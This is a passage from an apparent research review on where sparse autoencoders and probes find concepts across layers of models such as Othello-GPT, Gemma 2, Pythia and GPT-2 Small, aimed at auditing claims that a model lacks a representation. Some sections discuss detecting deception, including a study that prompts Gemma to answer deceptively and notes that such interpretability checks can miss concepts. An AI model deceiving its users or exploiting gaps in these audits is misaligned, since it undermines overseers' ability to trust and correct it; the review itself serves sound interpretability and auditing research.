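The model may not treat the board as 64 separate squares. One of Huben's latents seemed to fire when five squares in a line, F2 to F6, were all white. Learning such a latent can lower an SAE's sparsity penalty. Suppose that each of n squares adds a component of length 1 to the stream, that these components are perpendicular to each other, and that decoder directions also have length 1. Reconstructing the total with n separate latents takes activations that add up to n, while a single latent pointing along the sum needs an activation of only √n. For five squares, the penalty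 falls from 5λ to about 2.24λ. The rules of Othello create many lines of one colour, so such a latent would often be useful.

Quaisley suggested that Othello's rules make some combinations of squares so common that we should expect fewer single-square latents than in chess, where more positions are possible. Results from Karvonen and colleagues give this mixed support. Coverage was slightly lower in chess than in Othello (0.48 against 0.52), but it exceeded the random-weights baseline by more in chess. The comparison is rough because the chess test had 768 facts about twelve kinds of piece, many of them rare.

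I think the objection works better as an explanation of the SAE's behaviour than as a defence of using SAEs to show that a model lacks a representation. Edits along the direction for a single square change the model's moves as expected, so the model uses the states of single squares even if it also uses larger patterns. If the SAE has latents only for lines and clusters, an auditor looking for a concept such as "this square is mine" may find no match and wrongly conclude that the model does not represent it. Huben made much the same point in reply to his critics, saying that a model can have features that people would understand, and an SAE can learn many interpretable latents, without the two sets matching.

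### Depth affects probes, edits and SAEs differently

Although layer 3 was better for the SAE, probe accuracy in Othello models generally rises with depth. The model's use of the board representation peaks at an earlier layer than probe accuracy does. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023) found in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* that the representation's effect on the model's decisions depends on the layer and the size of the model. According to Millière and Buckner's summary, the representation is fully developed and used in the middle layers of deeper models, while shallow models fail to use it causally.

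*Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models* (Davis, Vasquez Ferrer and Sukthankar, 2026) tested probes, edits and SAEs at every layer of a 12-layer chess model trained on human games. Linear probes on the residual stream identified the contents of squares with 78% accuracy at the embeddings, 90% at layer 3 and 95% at layers 6–8, with slightly lower accuracy at later layers. To test whether the model used this information, the researchers subtracted a probe's direction to "remove" a piece. The model then gave an average of 89% of its probability to moves that were legal on the new board, compared with 41% without an edit. Edits had little effect before layer 3, worked best at layers 3–7 and worked less well after that.

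An edit at a late layer can fail because the model has already used the board to choose a move. A probe can still read the board from the residual stream, but fewer blocks are left to act on it. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"? (2025)* makes a related point about Li and colleagues' original experiments, which edited several layers in turn. Several layers build the board representation and several use it, so one layer may be enough to read the board but not to control the model fully.

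Davis and colleagues saw a different pattern from Huben's when they trained one SAE per layer, each with 12,288 latents, and tested probes based on those latents. Accuracy was only 77–78% through layer 5, no better than a probe on the embeddings alone, and peaked at 88% at layer 10. The SAE-based probe was 16 points less accurate than the ordinary one at layer 6 and five points less accurate at layer 10. Edits based on SAE latents barely improved on making no edit.

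One possible reason is that these SAEs were very sparse, averaging about 14 active latents. A chess game starts with 32 pieces, too many for each to have its own active latent. The test also differed from Huben's because it used a probe, which can combine many latents. Either way, the result is a reason not to assume that the middle layers are always best for SAEs.

Du, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *How GPT Learns Layer by Layer*, got results closer to Huben's. They trained SAEs at all layers of an 8-layer Othello model and looked for latents that track stability, meaning that a disc can no longer be flipped. Such latents were most common in layers 2–4, even though probe accuracy for the contents of squares rose with depth. Their threshold was 0.8 for stability and 0.7 for disc colour, so their counts are not comparable with Huben's. Their results also differed between random seeds, and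 they warn that a "stability" latent may respond to edges and corners instead.

Zhang (2026), in *Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning*, used a smaller 6×6 board and a 6-layer model, with layers numbered from 0. Probe accuracy rose from 79.0% at layer 0 to 98.0% at layer 4. Zhang then tried to predict when each SAE latent would fire, using small decision trees built from facts about the game. The share of latents that a tree could predict almost perfectly (F1 above 0.99) fell from 35.8% at layer 0 to 6.8% at layer 5. Many of the simple latents fired until someone played on a particular square, so they detected that the square was empty and were the same kind of latent as Huben's original nine.

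| Study | Game and model | Probes | SAE latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huben | Othello, 8 layers | 180 of 192 pairs readable at layer 6 | 9 pass at layer 6, up to 30 at layer 3 |
| Du and colleagues | Othello, 8 layers | Accuracy rises with depth | Stability latents most common in layers 2–4 |
| Zhang | 6×6 Othello, 6 layers (0–5) | Accuracy peaks at layer 4 | Share with simple rules falls from layer 0 to layer 5 |
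| Davis and colleagues | Chess, 12 layers | Accuracy peaks at layers 7–8 | Probes on latents peak at layer 10 |

The SAE column contains four different measurements, so the table cannot show which depth is best. It does show that high probe accuracy is a poor guide to where an SAE will have clear latents, yet researchers often use probe accuracy to choose the layer. Karvonen and colleagues trained their SAEs after the sixth layer partly because probes worked well there. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, chose layer 5 of the original Othello-GPT for the same reason. They tested how well eight kinds of SAE helped detect illegal moves from the size of the jump in activations between one move and the next. The best SAE raised AUROC from about 0.68 on the raw stream to about 0.75, so an SAE at a layer chosen by probe accuracy can still be useful.

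The SAE does worse at the later layer even though probes do better there. The most plausible explanation is that the board accounts for a smaller share of the residual stream's variance at that layer, which lowers an SAE's performance more than a probe's. The model's output depends mainly on which moves are legal, so later blocks may add a lot of information about those moves. One could check this by measuring the share of variance along the probe directions at each layer.

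### Searching what each block writes

All the SAEs above read the residual stream. *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (He, Ge and colleagues, 2024) instead trained dictionaries on the embeddings and on the output of every attention and MLP block, to find what each block adds to the stream. This is difficult to work out by comparing separate dictionaries for the stream before and after a block. The paper's Othello model was much smaller than the original, with 6 layers, a 128-dimensional residual stream and 1.2 million parameters.

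The latents changed with depth in a sensible order. Counting layers from 0, the blocks in layer 0 had many latents for the current move, some of which also represented which neighbouring disc the move flipped. From the attention block of layer 1 to the MLP block of layer 4, many latents represented the player's own discs or the opponent's. In layer 5, the attention output had latents for empty squares and the MLP output had latents for legal moves.

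He et al. report that their dictionaries contained every type of feature that earlier probing had found. This is consistent with Huben's 9 of 180, because one latent for an opponent's disc on f1 is enough to show that the type is present, even if the other 63 squares have no such latent. He et al. did not report what share of squares had a latent. Some of their latents also covered several squares. The strongest latent in one example came from the attention output of layer 2 and represented the state of six squares.

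The results show that dictionaries trained on block outputs can contain disc-ownership latents, which Huben's first SAE lacked. The activation site may not explain the difference, because the model, the dictionaries and the standard for a match also differed. A fair comparison would train dictionaries on the block outputs and the residual stream of one model, then score them on the same 192 pairs.

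## Gemma 2: searching every layer for known and unknown entities

The Othello results don't give a good rule for choosing a layer, since an SAE can do badly at the layer where a probe does best. One solution is to search every layer. Few researchers could do this on a modern language model before 2024, because training dozens of SAEs takes so much compute. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) then released *Gemma Scope*, a set of more than 400 SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, including one for every layer of the two smaller models. The project used over 20% as much compute as training GPT-3.

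In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used these SAEs to look for latents that separate entities a model can recall facts about from ones it can't. A model that represents this distinction could use it to refuse to answer instead of inventing a fact.

### The search

The researchers took basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata, between 7,487 and 10,895 of each. They asked Gemma 2 2B and 9B for facts about them, such as a player's birthplace or a film's director. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got all of them wrong, and they discarded the rest.

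They then read the residual stream at the last token of each entity's name, at every layer, and recorded which latents were active. The separation score of a latent for unknown entities is:

s_unknown = f_unknown − f_known

Here f is the share of a group's entities that activate the latent. The score for known entities is the same difference with the sign reversed. The difference is the p − q from the AUROC formula for Othello, so if a latent always fired at the same strength, Huben's pass mark of 0.9 AUROC would correspond to a separation score of 0.8.

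A latent that responds only to obscure basketball players could score high on players but be useless for songs. Ferrando and colleagues therefore scored each latent separately on the four entity types and kept its lowest score. After excluding latents that fired on more than 2% of tokens in random text, they chose the latent, from any layer, whose lowest score was highest.

The chosen latents also behaved as expected on the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. In Gemma 2 2B, the latent for unknown entities fired on 53% of the titles, and the latent for known entities fired on 6%.

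### What a search of one layer would have found

In Gemma 2 2B, the separation scores rose through the early layers, peaked around layer 9 of 26 and then levelled off. Latents in the early layers were weaker and more specific to one type of entity, while those that worked across all four types were mostly in the middle layers. Ferrando and colleagues saw the same broad pattern in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

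A researcher with an SAE for only an early layer might have found a weak latent for unknown players, but none that also worked for films, and wrongly concluded that the model has no general representation of whether it recognises an entity. Searching only a late layer would probably have avoided this mistake, because the scores did not fall much after the peak. In Othello-GPT, by contrast, SAEs did poorly on the later layers.

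The curve alone can't show whether the early layers lack the concept or their dictionaries missed it. A probe at the same site would test this. There is some reason to think the early layers lack it. The researchers found that attention heads in these layers merge the tokens of a name into its last token. Before that happens, the last token's vector holds little information about which entity the name refers to.

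### Steering the model with the latents

To test whether the model uses these latents, the researchers turned to the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, which Google had trained to refuse some questions it can't answer. They asked it 100 questions about unknown entities of each type and added a multiple of a latent's decoder direction to the residual stream:

x_new = x + αd

Adding the direction for unknown entities made the model refuse almost every question, while adding the direction for known entities slightly reduced refusals. As a control, the researchers did the same with ten random latents at the same layer and strength.

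α was large, about twice the norm of the stream, so this result shows more about what the direction can do than about what it normally does. A second test gives better evidence of normal use. The researchers edited every matrix that writes to the stream so that no block could write along the unknown-entity direction, and refusals fell sharply. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and in Llama the known-entity direction did not reduce refusals.

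### Answerability: two layers and misleading labels

Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, looked for a related concept, answerability, or whether the model can answer a question with the information it has. They used the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, which has 42 layers, and searched only layers 20 and 31, with 131,072 latents at each. They expected such an abstract concept to appear in middle and later layers. Gemma Scope also has a dictionary for this model at layer 9, which they did not search.

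The researchers selected latents using 2,000 examples from SQuAD, a dataset of questions about short passages, in which half of the passages did not contain the answer. They trained a small classifier on each latent and compared the best latents with a linear probe on the full residual stream at the same layer. At layer 31, the best latents reached an accuracy of about 0.8 and the probe about 0.9. Results at layer 20 were generally worse.

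The results on other datasets are more useful for judging absence claims. One dataset contains questions about the age of either a famous actor or a person with a made-up name, which is close to the distinction that Ferrando and colleagues studied. At layer 20, the SQuAD probe and most of the latents selected on SQuAD did badly on this dataset. But when Heindrich and colleagues selected latents using the dataset's own labels, they found some in the same dictionary that did well. The same happened with yes/no questions and with equations containing an undefined variable.

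This is a problem for the same-site probe test. The probe and the latents both failed on celebrities, even though the site carried the distinction, because the training labels covered only one kind of unanswerable question. The search by Ferrando and colleagues was partly protected against this because a latent had to work on all four entity types to rank first.

Comparing the two studies can't show how much the number of layers matters, because they also differed in concept, model version and token position. Heindrich and colleagues read the last token of the prompt rather than the last token of a name. They also tried unofficial SAEs for a Llama chat model and found no latent with adequate accuracy. They rightly did not conclude that Llama lacks the concept, since the SAEs could have missed it.

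### Which claims the public dictionaries can test

The released dictionaries largely determine which claims of absence most researchers can test. Tiwari and colleagues (discussed below) analysed layer 20 of a Gemma 2 chat model partly because a dictionary existed there, although earlier work had found the highest probe accuracy at layer 21.

McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, extended the collection to the newer Gemma 3 models. This is the coverage of both releases, with layers counted from 0:

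| Model | Residual stream | Per-head outputs and MLP outputs | Dictionaries with about 1 million latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, base | All 26 layers | All 26 layers | Residual stream, layers 5, 12 and 19 |
| Gemma 2 9B, base | All 42 layers | All 42 layers | Residual stream, layers 9, 20 and 31 |
| Gemma 2 9B, chat | Layers 9, 20 and 31 | None | None |
| Gemma 2 27B, base | Layers 10, 22 and 34 | None | None |
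| Gemma 3, five sizes, base and chat | All layers | All layers | Residual stream, four layers per model |

In the first release, the biggest gap is in the chat models, which are the ones people use. Gemma 2 2B's chat version has no dictionaries of its own, and 39 of the 42 layers of the 9B chat version have none. A researcher can apply the base model's dictionaries instead, as Ferrando and colleagues did successfully. But a concept that the model learned during chat training might have no latent in a dictionary trained on the base model, so a failed search would be weak evidence that the model lacks the concept.

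Gemma Scope 2 fills most of this gap. For the chat models, McDougall and colleagues continued training the base dictionaries on conversations in which Gemma wrote the responses, so concepts that come up mainly in chat are more likely to get a latent. They also trained some dictionaries from several random seeds, which lets a researcher check whether a missing latent is due to chance in one training run.

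If the frequency rule from Claude 3 Sonnet held for Gemma, a dictionary with 16,384 latents would often miss concepts rarer than one token in 16,000. The entity latents in Gemma 2 2B fire on roughly one token in 200, so they were easy to find by this standard. For a concept that appears once in a million tokens, only the largest dictionaries would likely have a latent, and they cover the residual stream at three or four layers per model.

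### Chance hits

Searching more layers also makes it easier to find a latent that fits the concept by luck. The smallest Gemma Scope dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B have 16,384 latents at each of 26 layers:

26 × 16,384 = 425,984

Suppose none of these latents tracks the concept, but each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of passing the test. The search would still produce about 43 hits, compared with one or two from a single layer. Searching the 131,072-latent dictionaries at all 42 layers of Gemma 2 9B would produce about 550.

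The researcher could make the test stricter. To keep the chance of any false hit at 5%, the false-positive rate for each latent would have to be about one in 8.5 million. But a latent that tracks the concept imperfectly might then fail too, and the researcher would wrongly report that the dictionary has no such latent.

Testing twice on different data is usually better. A lenient first test that passes one unrelated latent in 1,000 would give about 426 chance hits. If the researcher then retests only those on new examples, with a false-positive rate of one in 10,000, the expected number that pass both tests by chance is 0.04. This works only if the new examples played no part in choosing the latents. Ferrando and colleagues split their entities into 50% for training, 10% for validation and 40% for testing, and used songs released later as a further check.

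The number of labelled examples also matters. If every latent fired at random on 10% of entities, whether known or unknown, the highest separation score among the 425,984 latents would be about 0.06 with 1,000 entities in each group and about 0.45 with 20 in each group. A score of 0.45 could easily be mistaken for a real finding. Chance therefore probably explains little of the entity result, but it would be a serious concern for an auditor with a few dozen examples of a model behaving deceptively.

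### Hits that are not luck

Held-out data cannot remove a confound, another property that accompanies the concept in both datasets. For example, the names of well-known entities tend to be more predictable, so a "known entity" latent might just respond to predictable tokens. Ferrando and colleagues checked this on ordinary web text and found almost no correlation between the latents' activations and how well the model had predicted the token.

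In *Interpreting Narrative Mechanisms in Language Models*, Liu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) searched every layer of GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B for components that respond to how story-like a text is. They tested attention heads, MLP neurons and residual-stream SAE latents on 13,530 passages that language models had rated from 1 to 5 for this quality, and kept every component whose activation had a rank correlation of at least 0.5 with the ratings.

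In Gemma 2 2B they kept 2,529 of the 425,984 latents (0.6%). Luck can't explain this, because with that many passages an unrelated latent would reach a correlation of even 0.03 only about once in 10,000 times. But the automatic descriptions of many of these latents mention punctuation or grammar. One latent with a correlation of 0.86 is described as "punctuation and sentence endings". The passages came from 18 genres, including fables and legal documents, which differ in many ways besides how story-like they are. Within single genres, the median correlation for Gemma's selected latents was only 0.27, although a smaller range of ratings also lowers a correlation.

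Liu and colleagues then tested the selected components on 394 passages that people had rated. They removed the latents' contributions from the residual stream and measured how much worse the model became at predicting the text. In Gemma, the increase in loss correlated at 0.86 with how story-like the passage was, compared with 0.07 for random sets of the same number of latents. The test ruled out the two attention heads selected in GPT-2 Small, which had a correlation of −0.01.

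The result for latents is weaker than it looks. Liu and colleagues selected latents that are more active on stories, so removing them changes the model's activations more on stories, and some extra loss there is likely even if the latents represent only punctuation. The random sets did not match the selected latents' activity. Better evidence comes from a task in which the model picks the right ending for a short story. Removing the selected latents lowered Gemma's accuracy in English by 9.1 percentage points more than removing random ones, while on science questions it did no more damage than random removal. But the researchers removed all 2,529 latents together, so the experiment doesn't show which of them matter.

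### Readable but not used

Even a latent or probe that tracks the right concept may have little to do with how the model behaves. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues tested this with a probe for truth in *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026). They gave the chat version of Gemma 2 9B factual statements, told it to answer deceptively with "True" or "False", and read the residual stream at layer 20. A single direction separated true statements from false ones with an AUROC of 0.98, but removing it changed only 18.1% of the model's answers.

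They then used an SAE to find out which parts of the direction mattered. They ranked the latents by how closely each decoder direction aligned with the probe and, separately, by how sensitive the model's answer was to a small change in the latent. Only 12 latents were in the top 100 of both rankings. Removing 16 latents that ranked high in both changed 13% of answers, and removing 54 changed 27%. Removing equally large sets that ranked high only for alignment with the probe changed 6%, and removing random sets changed 1%. The probe-only latents had a much larger effect on the probe's reading than the latents that ranked high in both.

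The gap was smaller when Tiwari and colleagues ranked the latents on half of the statements and tested them on the other half. The shared latents then changed 12.2% of answers and the probe-only latents 8.5%. The study also covers only one main task at one layer of one model, but it is good evidence that a researcher can't identify the latents a model uses just by checking which ones align with an accurate probe.

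An auditor has to separate the claim that a model does not represent a concept from the claim that it does not use it. Reliable evidence from a simple probe is enough to refute the first claim, but testing the second requires interventions. If an intervention at one layer has no effect, the model may still use the concept. It may have already used it at an earlier layer, as probably happened with late edits in the board-game models, or it may have another copy of the information at a different token position.

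Testing only the best-scoring latent can also be misleading. Ferrando and colleagues found that later attention heads attend less to the name of an unknown entity, and that adding an unknown-entity direction can cause this. But in Gemma 2 9B, the top unknown-entity latent reduced attention significantly more than a random latent in only one of ten comparisons, while the second-ranked latent did so in nine. A researcher who tested only the top latent might have concluded that the 9B model does not use information about whether an entity is known to direct its attention.

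## Pythia: how far one layer speaks for the others

Ferrando and colleagues could search every layer of Gemma 2 2B because Google had trained a dictionary for each one. Few models have such a set, so researchers often search one layer and hope that the result also holds for neighbouring layers. This is reasonable because each layer only adds to the residual stream, and most of what it receives passes through unchanged. Some of the best evidence on how far one layer's results extend to others comes from Pythia, a family of open models of different sizes from the research group EleutherAI.

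### One dictionary for every layer

Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024), in *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, trained a single SAE on the residual stream of all layers. They treated the vectors from different layers as separate training examples, so a 24-layer model supplies 24 examples per token. Training this SAE takes about as much compute as training one SAE per layer on the same text, but every layer shares the same latents, so a researcher can follow one latent through the model.

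The main SAEs had 64 times as many latents as the stream has dimensions, with 32 latents active on each vector. On five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, they explained 89–92% of the variance, about as much as SAEs trained on single layers.

Latents were often active at only one layer for a given token, and that layer could differ between tokens and prompts. The researchers had expected a latent to switch on at some layer and stay on through the later ones, because the residual stream preserves information.

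To measure this, they turned each latent's activations on a token into a distribution over layers. If z_j(t, ℓ) is the activation of latent j on token t at layer ℓ, then:

P(L = ℓ | t, j) = z_j(t, ℓ) / Σ z_j(t, ℓ′), summing over all layers ℓ′

The variance of this distribution is zero if the latent is active at one layer and grows as its activity spreads. Variances also depend on how many layers a model has, so the researchers compared ratios:

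| Ratio | Result |
|---|---|
| Variance for one latent over all tokens, relative to the variance over all latents and tokens | 54–88% |
| Variance for one latent on one token, relative to the variance for that latent over all tokens | Roughly 1–10% |

Over many tokens, a typical latent is active at many layers, but on any one token its activity is much more concentrated. The percentage in the top row tended to be higher for larger models, whose neighbouring layers are also more alike. This trend did not appear in another measure, the share of layers at which a latent was active on at least 10,000 of 10 million tokens.

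The 1–10% figure is easy to misread because variance grows with the square of the number of layers a latent spans. A latent that is equally active at n consecutive layers has a variance of (n² − 1)/12, so activity spread evenly over all 24 layers of Pythia-1.4B has a variance of about 48. If a latent's variance over all tokens is 80% of that, then 1–10% of the latent's variance corresponds to a run of two to seven layers. In the 6-layer Pythia-70M, the same percentages correspond to less than two layers. The result is compatible with some persistence across layers in the larger models, though much less than the researchers had expected.

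A latent can also switch off while the concept is still there. Only 32 latents can be active on a vector, so larger components may push it out at the next layer, or the concept's direction may change so that a different latent takes over. Lawson and colleagues looked in the dictionary for near-copies of the same direction for use at different layers, and found few. This check would miss a concept whose direction had changed a lot.

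### Translating the layers into a common basis

Lawson and colleagues tested the changing-direction explanation with a tool that Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*. A language model computes its next-token prediction from the residual stream at the last layer. The tuned lens reads a prediction from an earlier layer by first applying a learned transformation, called a translator:

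h′ = Aₗhₗ + bₗ

The model's output step then turns h′ into a prediction. Training adjusts the matrix Aₗ and offset bₗ for each layer so that this prediction matches the model's final one as closely as possible.

Belrose and colleagues needed translators because representations drift with depth. In Pythia 12B, they compared layers by the covariance of their residual stream activations. After they removed two outlier dimensions, the similarity fell smoothly as the layers got further apart. A translator trained at one layer usually worked at nearby layers with a modest loss in accuracy, and the loss was larger where the covariances were less alike (a rank correlation of −0.78).

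Lawson and colleagues applied ready-made translators to the stream before the SAE and reversed them afterwards. If latents switch off because directions change between layers, translation should keep them on across more layers. On single tokens, it did. But the ratio over all tokens fell to 37–41%, the opposite of what the researchers expected.

This is weak evidence against drift. The translators learn to preserve whatever affects the next token, so their training does little to align a concept that hardly affects that token.

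The team also trained ordinary SAEs on single layers of three Pythia models and tested them on the other layers. Each SAE did best on the layer it was trained on. In Pythia-410M, reconstruction error changed sharply between the SAEs trained on layers 4 and 5, so even adjacent layers can be very different. A researcher who runs one layer's SAE on the next layer's activations could miss a concept for this reason alone.

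### Matching latents between layers

Other researchers train a separate SAE at each layer and look for pairs of latents that represent the same thing. *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs* (Balcells, Lerner and colleagues, 2024) does this for GPT-2 Small, a 12-layer model. It counts a latent as passed on if its activations correlate at 0.95 or higher with those of some latent in the next layer. By this standard, more than half of the latents disappeared at each layer, rising to 80% in later layers. Some lasted much longer, such as a latent for the word "panic" that had a close match at every layer from 0 to 6.

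When a latent has no match in the next layer, the layer itself may lack the concept, or only its SAE dictionary may. To find out which, Balcells and colleagues looked for the unmatched latents' directions in the part of the next layer's activations that the SAE had failed to reconstruct. They found no sign of those directions and suggest that the features may have split or merged. They checked only the old directions, so they could not have detected a concept that had moved to a new one.

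Much of the apparent turnover between layers could also come from SAE training. Delisle and Tan retrained SAEs on the same layer and found that many latents had no close match between runs, although the studies define a match differently.

*Mechanistic Permutability* (Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov, 2024) gives the most useful estimate of how many layers a latent's meaning persists. For Gemma 2 2B, it paired each latent with exactly one latent at another layer by comparing the SAEs' weights. A language model then judged from automatic descriptions whether the two had the same meaning. Starting from layers 10, 12 and 20, similarity declined gradually but remained significant for about five layers. Before layer 10, almost no pairs had the same meaning, perhaps because the SAEs for those layers differ in how many latents are active at once. Forcing every latent to have a partner also produces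 some false pairs, so meanings seem to persist for fewer layers than they do.

The studies disagree about late layers. Balcells and colleagues found the most turnover there, whereas Laptev and colleagues found that the share of latents carried over from the previous layer rises from about layer 16 onward in Gemma 2 2B. The studies used different models and matching methods, and either difference could explain the disagreement.

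Persistence also depends on the kind of latent. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) measured how similar latent directions were between layers 0 and 1, relative to random pairs of vectors. Latents that respond to a single token were 10.7 standard deviations more similar than chance, while those that respond to several unrelated things were 4.0 above it. The concepts that matter in an audit, such as deception, depend on context, so how long a single-word latent persists is a poor guide to how long they will.

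Comparing the directions of latents can miss relationships between them. Droste, Adriano and colleagues (2026), in *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery*, studied how a latent in the residual stream and a latent in the next MLP output combine to produce a latent in the following layer. They removed the MLP latent and measured how the resulting latent changed. Between layers 7 and 8 of Pythia-160M, 38,125 combinations showed a strong effect (at least two standard deviations). In 88% of these, neither source latent had a cosine similarity of 0.7 or more with the result, so a search for similar directions would have missed the link. In Gemma 3 4B, where only the top-ranked candidates were counted, the figure was 54%. The ranking favoured pairs that predict the result better together than separately, which probably raised both figures. Still, a latent that seems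 new may have been built from concepts already present in the previous layer.

### Predicting a later layer from an earlier one

The strongest evidence that layers overlap comes from Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *ReSAE*. They argue that SAEs trained separately on each layer waste latents by learning the same content repeatedly. Their residualized SAE removes what an earlier layer can predict. For an earlier layer x and a later layer y, they fit an affine map (a matrix plus an offset) and subtract its prediction:

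r = h_y − (A h_x + c)

They then train the later layer's SAE on the remainder r. To rebuild the full activation, they add the map's prediction back.

The affine maps explained a large share of the later layer's variance in both Pythia-1.4B and Gemma 2 9B. In Gemma, the average share fell as the layers got farther apart. The team tested spacings of four, six and eight layers.

Poduval and colleagues studied layers 0, 6, 12 and 18 of Pythia-1.4B. They trained linear classifiers on the five most useful latents from all four layers to classify text such as biographies, product reviews and news. With 40 active latents per layer, accuracy was 0.879 for residualized SAEs and 0.849 for ordinary ones. With 320, the gap nearly closed. This fits the idea that when few latents can be active, an ordinary SAE uses some of them for content carried forward from earlier layers.

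The gain may be weaker evidence about individual latents than it seems. With ordinary SAEs, the best five latents from four layers could include several versions of the same one, while residualized SAEs are less likely to produce such duplicates. Ordinary SAEs also did better on a test of removing a misleading attribute without damaging the rest.

If layer 6 represents a concept and the map predicts it at layer 12, the residualized SAE for layer 12 is not supposed to have a latent for it. A researcher would therefore have to search the SAEs for all the selected layers before concluding that layer 12 lacks the concept.

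### Why a good prediction can miss a concept

The affine maps suggest that neighbouring layers are much alike, but the multi-layer SAE suggests that latents rarely persist across layers. Both can be true because a map's score averages over all the variance, and a concept may account for very little of it.

Suppose a map from layer 12 explains 90% of the variance at layer 13, and one concept accounts for 0.09% of layer 13's total variance. Layer 13 could add 111 separate concepts of that size within the unexplained 10%, and the map would still explain 90% of the variance.

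The score is even less informative about concepts that disappear, because it measures how much of the later layer the earlier one can predict, and an erased concept is no longer in the later layer. If layer 13 copied layer 12 exactly but set one direction to zero, the map would explain 100% of the variance in layer 13 even though the concept encoded in that direction was gone.

A concept can also survive intact in a new direction. Suppose that h′ = Ah + c exactly and that A has an inverse. If a probe with weights w reads a concept from h, then a new probe can read exactly the same value from h′:

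w·h = w′·(h′ − c), where w′ = (A⁻¹)ᵀw

The old weights w may produce meaningless output when applied to h′. A multi-layer SAE has the same problem because each latent has one fixed direction for all layers, so the SAE would need another latent to keep tracking the concept.

Small changes in a concept's direction accumulate across layers. If a direction has a cosine similarity of 0.95 with its version one layer earlier, and each turn is towards a new direction perpendicular to all the earlier ones, the similarity after ten layers is 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60. At 0.9 per layer, it is 0.35. A detector may therefore work well at the next layer but fail ten layers away, even if the model has kept the concept throughout. Crosscoders, which learn a separate direction for each layer, let researchers measure this drift.

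### What a failed search says about other layers

A simple example shows how quickly the evidence weakens with distance. Suppose a language model has 24 layers and a 50% chance of representing a certain concept. If it does, one layer, equally likely to be any of the 24, writes the concept to the residual stream, where it stays. A researcher searches the stream after layer 12 and finds nothing, using either a probe that always detects the concept if it is present or an SAE that lacks a latent for 40% of the concepts present, like the dictionary that missed some London boroughs.

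| Chance that the concept is present after | Before the search | After the probe fails | After the SAE search fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 12 | 25% | 0% | 12% |
| Layer 13 | 27% | 3% | 14% |
| Layer 22 | 46% | 28% | 36% |

The failed probe at layer 12 is strong evidence that layer 13 also lacks the concept, because only one more layer could have added it. It is much weaker evidence about layer 22, because ten more layers could have added it. The failed SAE search is weaker evidence than the probe even about layer 13, mostly because the concept may already have been present at layer 12.

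The table assumes that concepts last, so a failed probe at layer 12 rules out every earlier layer. If a concept lasts only five layers, a failed probe at layer 12 still lowers the chance for layer 13 from 10% to 2%, but the chance for layer 22 stays at about 10%. The probe also gives almost no evidence about layer 2, so the search would miss a concept that the model used and erased early on.

If a concept stays readable for at least n consecutive layers, a reliable probe refitted at every nth layer will find it, as long as the first and last probes are close enough to the ends of the model. The five-layer estimate for Gemma 2 would suggest a probe every four or five layers, but it is an average over matched latents from layer 10 onwards, and individual concepts may not last as long. Probes take little compute to fit at every layer, so there is little reason to rely on this estimate when labels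 are available.

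## GPT-2 Small: attention outputs, MLP outputs and the residual stream compared

The Pythia studies searched only the residual stream, at different layers. A researcher can also search the attention or MLP output within a single layer. Much of the work on attention outputs uses GPT-2 Small, a 2019 OpenAI model with 12 layers, 12 attention heads per layer and a 768-dimensional residual stream.

### Tracing a latent back to heads and words

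Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained one SAE for each layer's attention block. Each SAE was trained on the concatenated outputs of the layer's 12 heads, before the output projection mixes them. A separate SAE for each head would have split up any feature that several heads write together. The researchers expected to find the same features after the projection, because it is a linear map. This is reasonable but not guaranteed, because the projection stretches some directions and shrinks others, so a component large enough to get a latent before the projection could be too small to get one afterwards.

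The advantage of reading the heads before they merge is that a latent's activation splits into parts that each have a known origin. Kissane and colleagues call this direct feature attribution. Before the SAE sets weak entries to zero, a latent's value (leaving out a constant) is the dot product of its encoder weights w with the activations. Because the activations are 12 vectors end to end, the weights divide into 12 slices:

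w·z = w₁·z₁ + w₂·z₂ + … + w₁₂·z₁₂

Each term is one head's contribution. Since a head's output is a weighted sum of value vectors, each term splits again by position. If head j gives position t′ an attention weight of Aⱼ(t, t′), and the value vector there is vⱼ(t′), then position t′ contributes:

Σⱼ Aⱼ(t, t′) wⱼ·vⱼ(t′)

These two sums show which heads activated a latent and which earlier words the information came from. But the method takes the attention weights as given, so it cannot explain why a head attended to those words.

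### What the attention dictionaries contain

For each layer, two of the researchers judged whether 30 randomly chosen latents had clear explanations. They found one for 80% of the latents on average, from 60% in layer 8 to 97% in layers 0, 2 and 4. The percentages are rough because there were only 30 latents per layer (the 95% interval for layer 8 is 41% to 77%), and the raters were judging their own SAEs.

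Three families of latents appeared in every model they studied. One tracks the immediate context, such as being inside a question, and another tracks the topic of a whole passage, such as pets. The third is for induction, which means continuing a sequence the way it went before. For example, if "black" was followed by "board" earlier in a text, an induction latent fires on the next "black" and raises the probability of "board". GPT-2 Small also had latents for repeated words, the next item in a numbered series, and names about to be copied from earlier in the text.

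The induction family shows that attention dictionaries can also be too small, like the dictionary that missed London boroughs. In a small two-layer model, Kissane and colleagues found 586 candidates for latents of the form "this word is next by induction", and 450 of them passed an automatic test of that behaviour, compared with 3 of 500 control latents. But the dictionary had only 16,384 latents, while the model's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens. A search for one particular word's induction latent would therefore usually fail, even if the model handled that word like any other.

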